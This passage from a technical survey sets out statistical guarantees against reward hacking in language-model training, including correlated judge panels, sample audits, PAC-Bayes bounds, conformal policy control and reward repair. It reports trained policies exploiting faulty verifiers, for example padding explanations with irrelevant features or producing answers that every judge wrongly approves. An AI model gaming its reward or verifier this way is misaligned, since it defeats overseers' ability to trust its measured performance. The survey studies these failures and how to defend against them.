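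The paper acknowledges the problem for three judges but suggests that 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 would get a useful bound at $b=0.2$. But by its own formula, such panels have an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 3.6 to 4.4, and a useful bound at $b=0.2$ requires more than 25.

Shared mistakes matter even when the average error rate is low. Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority approves 0.9% of bad answers. If instead all five wrongly approve the same 5% of bad answers and their other mistakes are independent, the correlation between their mistakes is 0.47, close to the measured values, and a majority approves 5.1%. Adding judges can't bring this below 5%, and a policy trained against the panel would learn to produce the bad answers that every judge approves.

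Partition and vote avoids one source of shared mistakes by giving each voter its own records. If a panel's judges all learned from the same public preference dataset, one poisoned record could affect every judge. A developer who trains the judges could divide the data among them, so that each record trains only one judge.

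## Guarantees from checking a sample of outputs

Most of the guarantees so far depend on assumptions about the scorer's errors. Developers can instead measure those errors by sampling outputs from the policy they plan to deploy and having experts establish the true reward of each.

### Checking the final policy

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each output, and experts check 300 fresh outputs of the final policy and find none that the verifier wrongly accepted. If the rate of wrong acceptances were 1%, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}=4.9\%$, and at higher rates it would be even lower. The experts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If it is, the reward gap is below 0.01, because the score exceeds the true reward only on wrongly accepted outputs, and by at most 1.

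With no failures among $n$ checks, the upper limit is about $3/n$. Failures raise it:

| Wrong acceptances among 300 checks | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

This certificate requires no limit on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and no analysis of the scorer's network, but it covers only the policy that produced the outputs. If experts check outputs from the reference policy and developers then apply best-of-10 sampling, the rate can grow tenfold, so 300 clean checks guarantee only a rate below 10%.

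The checked outputs must be drawn at random, on the kind of prompts the policy will receive in use, and the experts must be able to recognise a bad output. If they might miss half of the bad ones, the limit doubles to 2%. Sampling is impractical for ruling out very rare failures, since showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million outputs takes about three million checks that find no failure.

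### What it costs to reuse the checks

The calculation also fails if the checks influenced the choice of policy. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each with a 1% rate of wrong acceptances, and check 300 outputs of each. The chance that at least one version passes every check is 63%, so a perfect result for the best version is weak evidence. If they divide the 5% chance of error equally among the versions, the upper limit on the rate for a version that passes every check rises to 2.0%. Keeping the limit at 1% would take 597 checks per version.

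This correction requires a list of versions fixed in advance. Often, though, one round of results determines what the developers try next. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a limit that covers any way of choosing. Let $\mu_i$ be the true average for policy $i$, $\phi_i$ its average over $n$ independent checks, and $T$ the policy the developers choose. If single results are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, then

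$$\bigl|\mathbb E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\bigr|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;\phi)}{n}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the choice depends on chance features of the sample. It is zero if the developers choose before seeing any results. Mutual information is a KL divergence, and this square-root limit is the same as the one for KL penalties.

A yes-or-no verdict has $\sigma\le\tfrac12$. For 300 checks, the limits are:

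| What the developers learn before choosing | Information (nats) | Largest average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One pass-or-fail result | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Which of 20 versions did best | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Ten pass-or-fail results | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| All 300 verdicts | 208 | 0.59 |

More checks don't help in the last row, because each new verdict also gives the developers more information to fit. Choosing at random among the five best versions, instead of taking the best, lowers the limit in the third row from 0.07 to 0.05. All these limits apply to the average over repeated samples, so the error from a single sample can exceed them.

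### Bounds for a policy trained on the same data

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow developers to measure a policy on the data that trained it. Before seeing the data, they give every possible policy $\pi$ a weight $P(\pi)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. The weights divide up the chance of error $\delta$, just as the 20 versions shared the 5%. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $m$ independent prompts, the following then holds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

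$$\hat J(\pi)\;\ge\;\text{average score on the sample}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(\pi))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A common choice assigns a weight of about $2^{-C}$ to a policy that takes $C$ bits to describe. The bound is then tight only for policies with short descriptions. Language models can meet this condition despite their size, because developers need to describe only how training changed a published model, and they can make that change small.

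Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning on a verifier's verdicts. Then they trained a student to imitate the teacher, adjusting only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The change fits in less than a kilobyte, and the student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

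A language model also answers at random, so the score on a prompt varies. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind each answer as an extra input, which makes the answer a fixed function of prompt and noise. To estimate the average score, they drew 64 answers to each of 4,096 training prompts. At 95% confidence, their formula subtracts the following from the student's average score:

| Domain | Training prompts | Bits to describe the change | Amount subtracted |
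|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

The resulting lower bounds on accuracy are 9 to 51 percentage points above the untrained model's accuracy. The teacher's own change takes 14,796 times as many bits to encode on average. At that length, the formula for mathematics would subtract about 9 from a score that can't exceed 1.

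For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also report a floor of 0.56 on the reward they used in training, which ranges from −1 to 1. The student averaged 0.64 and the untrained model 0.04. The reported floor is 0.08 below the student's average, but with a reward range of 2, their formula appears to subtract 0.12. That would put the floor at 0.52, still far above the untrained model's average.

Fresh prompts would have given a better result. A second theorem in the paper covers policies chosen without looking at the evaluation data and has no term for description length. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, it subtracts only 0.024, and it also applies to the uncompressed teacher. Developers could get this result by setting aside 1% of the mathematics prompts. The PAC-Bayes bound is mainly useful when all the data has been used, or when developers want to compare many policies on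 the same data.

### From a floor on the score to a floor on the true reward

All of these floors apply to the verifier's verdict. In the programming domain, for example, an answer counts as correct if it passes the unit tests supplied with the task. Generalisation doesn't help if the verifier is wrong, because exploits can generalise too. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, a valid generalisation bound could certify an acceptance rate near 99% for a policy that was almost always wrong.

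A small number of expert checks can connect the two rewards. Suppose automatic tests show with 95% confidence that the verifier accepts at least 60% of a policy's outputs. Experts then find no errors in 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs, which shows with 95% confidence that at least 99% of accepted outputs are correct. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, in which case at least $0.60\times0.99=59.4\%$ of all outputs are correct. If the experts instead checked 300 outputs chosen at random, whether accepted or not, and found 60% correct, the lower bound at the same confidence would be only about 56%. The first bound is higher because the acceptance rate is estimated from a large automatically tested sample, so the experts only need to estimate the error rate among accepted outputs.

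Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, study rules that choose between two medical treatments for each patient. The recorded outcome $R$ may be too optimistic, so they link it to the true outcome by assuming a known allowance $U$ such that the true outcome is always at least $R-U$. If treatment A has an outcome of 0.8 and an allowance of 0.3, while B has 0.7 and 0.1, then B has the better guaranteed outcome, 0.6 against 0.5. An allowance that is the same for every patient and treatment does not change the ranking unless it pushes some outcomes below zero, because the method sets those to zero.

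They apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the reduced outcomes. For a random choice of rule from a distribution $Q$, the true value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least the average reduced outcome in the data minus

$$\left(\frac2\varepsilon-1\right)\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta8\right).$$

Here $P$ is the prior distribution over rules, $n$ the number of patients, $\eta$ a number fixed in advance, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest probability any patient had of receiving either treatment. With 10,000 patients, a KL divergence of 5, $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\eta$, the amount is 0.06 if a coin flip assigned the treatments. If some patients had only a 5% chance of one treatment, the amount rises to 0.78, because the data then provide little information about rules that choose that treatment.

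Checking a sample of records can bound how often $R-U$ fails to be a floor, though it can't prove that the floor holds for every patient. If it fails in at most 1% of the records and a coin flip assigned the treatments, a new treatment rule can at most double that share, to 2%. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the floor falls by at most 0.02.

### Letting a trusted policy's data set the limit

A quantilizer limits the density ratio to a number that its designers choose. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the limit from checked outputs of a trusted policy. The developers state a tolerance $\alpha$ for some loss, such as the share of answers with a false claim. The trusted policy must already meet it. The deployed policy is

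$$\pi_\beta(y)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi(y),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy. A small $\beta$ reproduces the trusted policy and a large one reproduces the new policy. To sample from $\pi_\beta$, the system can draw from the trusted policy and keep each output with probability $\min\{1,w(y)/\beta\}$, where $w$ is the density ratio.

The developers know both policies' probabilities, so they can estimate the loss of $\pi_\beta$ without deploying it. They weight each checked output by how much more likely $\pi_\beta$ makes it, then add one imaginary output with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. They start with a small $\beta$ and raise it until the weighted average loss would exceed $\alpha$.

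Suppose the trusted policy takes a bold action 5% of the time and the new policy 80% of the time. Bold actions do harm in 30% of cases and ordinary ones in 2%, so the trusted policy does harm 3.4% of the time and the new policy 24.4%. If the tolerance is 10%, the ideal setting is $\beta=1.6$, which allows bold actions 29% of the time. The imaginary output lowers that share to 27% with 1,000 checked outputs in exactly these proportions and to 17% with 100, so the method allows fewer bold actions when there is less evidence.

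The theorem limits the expected loss to

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ is roughly the proportional change in $\beta$ from replacing one checked output. For $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit is 0.145. The calibration does not compute $\epsilon$, so developers can't simply read the limit off their data. The guarantee is also an average over prompts and over possible samples of checks. If the loss is the amount by which a scorer overrates an output, the theorem gives a ceiling on the average reward gap.

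Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records violated an artificial constraint. The three datasets covered robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance, and in some cases the learner also made smaller prediction errors than without control. In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulation of molecule design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Control slightly improved the best results, but only at tolerances above 60%, which few safety applications would accept.

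A related method filters false claims out of medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. However, it adjusts only the filter and leaves the policy unchanged.

Computing the theorem's exact weights requires summing over all orderings of the data, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them and estimate the largest weight from samples. A sample can miss the output with the largest weight, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments.

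### Auditing throughout training

Moya and colleagues use audits to steer training rather than to judge its result. Each audit shows whether a response the verifier accepted is correct. The method adds a correction to each training update that makes the wrong responses found by audits less likely. It first removes any part of the correction that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate, which is the share of responses the verifier accepts. This rate is the sum of the correctly and wrongly accepted shares, so the correction raises the correct share by as much as it lowers the wrong one.

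The theorem's coverage condition is that the policy never produces a wrongly accepted response outside the audited set at any time during training. Under this and further conditions, the wrong share at time $t$ is at most

$$q(t)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\bigr).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $D$ is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward favours wrong responses, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. If 30% of accepted responses are wrong at the start and $D/(4\lambda\kappa)=0.1$, the bound is 11% when $\lambda\kappa t$ reaches 3, and it never falls below 10%.

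The condition on $\kappa$ requires $p\,q\,\|v\|^2\ge\kappa$, where $v$ is the average gradient of the log probability of wrong responses, with the part that affects acceptance removed. If the length of $v$ has an upper limit, as in simple models with fixed, bounded features, the left-hand side shrinks to zero as $q$ does, so the condition fails before the wrong responses disappear. For example, if $\|v\|^2\le2$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the theorem can't apply once fewer than 5% of accepted responses are wrong.

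Auditors don't always need to check every accepted response. If they select responses at random with known probabilities, they can weight each wrong one they find by one over its probability of selection. The correction is then right on average, but rare audits make it noisy. If auditors check one response in 100, each wrong response they find counts 100 times, and a single update may go in the wrong direction. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct response.

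The theorem describes when audits should work, but it gives no number for a particular model because nobody measures $D$ or $\kappa$ during training. Checking a fresh sample of the finished policy's outputs does give such a number, whether or not training met the theorem's conditions.

### Training runs with a known true reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every output. A model explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, citing some of the request's ten features. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against faulty verifiers for 150 steps and also scored every output with the program.

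One verifier checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to include them, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. On 96 requests under policies the model had never seen, its measured reward was 0.940, so testing the faulty score on new cases would have made the training look successful. But its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

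The 96 exact checks reveal a gap of 0.27, but certifying the fall in true reward is harder. With 96 checks and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.12 at 95% confidence, which is about twice the fall. A margin of 0.03 would take about 1,700 checks.

Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the verifiers before training by measuring how often each ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 21% for the verifier that ignores padding and 50% for one that checks only the decision. Training against the second verifier produced almost no learning, because in 137 of the 150 steps all answers to a request got the same reward. A verifier with an outdated copy of the access policy gave scores more than 0.3 too low but ranked explanations well, and training against it did no harm.

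The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. When the researchers repeated the padding experiment on other models and software, true reward was lower than with exact training in all ten runs. The drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. In both sets of experiments, verifiers that overrate did more damage relative to their ranking errors than verifiers that underrate. These patterns come from one narrow task and are not guarantees.

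### Spending labels on a better scorer

Developers can also use labels to improve the score before optimising it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, update the correction and repeat. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the current reward encourages.

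Suppose the reward for a traffic system is average speed, and the trained policy learns to block a motorway entrance. It scores 10 and the reference policy scores 6, but people prefer the reference. The correction could lower the first score or raise the second. The method favours lowering the first, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. It also keeps the correction small wherever the original reward already matches people's preferences. The method weakens both tendencies over successive rounds, in case the original reward isn't too high.

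Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this repair needs far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For a version that explores more widely, they also prove a limit on cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. This limit matches that of an earlier method up to constant factors. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall tends to zero, but it does not certify the policy from any particular round. The comparisons used for the repair can't certify that policy either, because the policy depends on them.

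One set of labelled outputs can also test many candidate scorers, because an output's true reward doesn't depend on the scorer. If 100 scorers are tested on the same 300 labelled outputs, we can be 95% confident that every scorer that makes no errors on them has an error rate below 2.5%. With 10,000 scorers, the limit would be 4.0%.

These limits apply to the policy that produced the labelled outputs. Best-of-10 sampling with the chosen scorer could raise the error rate from 2.5% to 25%. Labelling another 300 of the selected outputs and finding no errors would lower the limit to 1%, provided that the developers don't use those labels to change the scorer or the policy.
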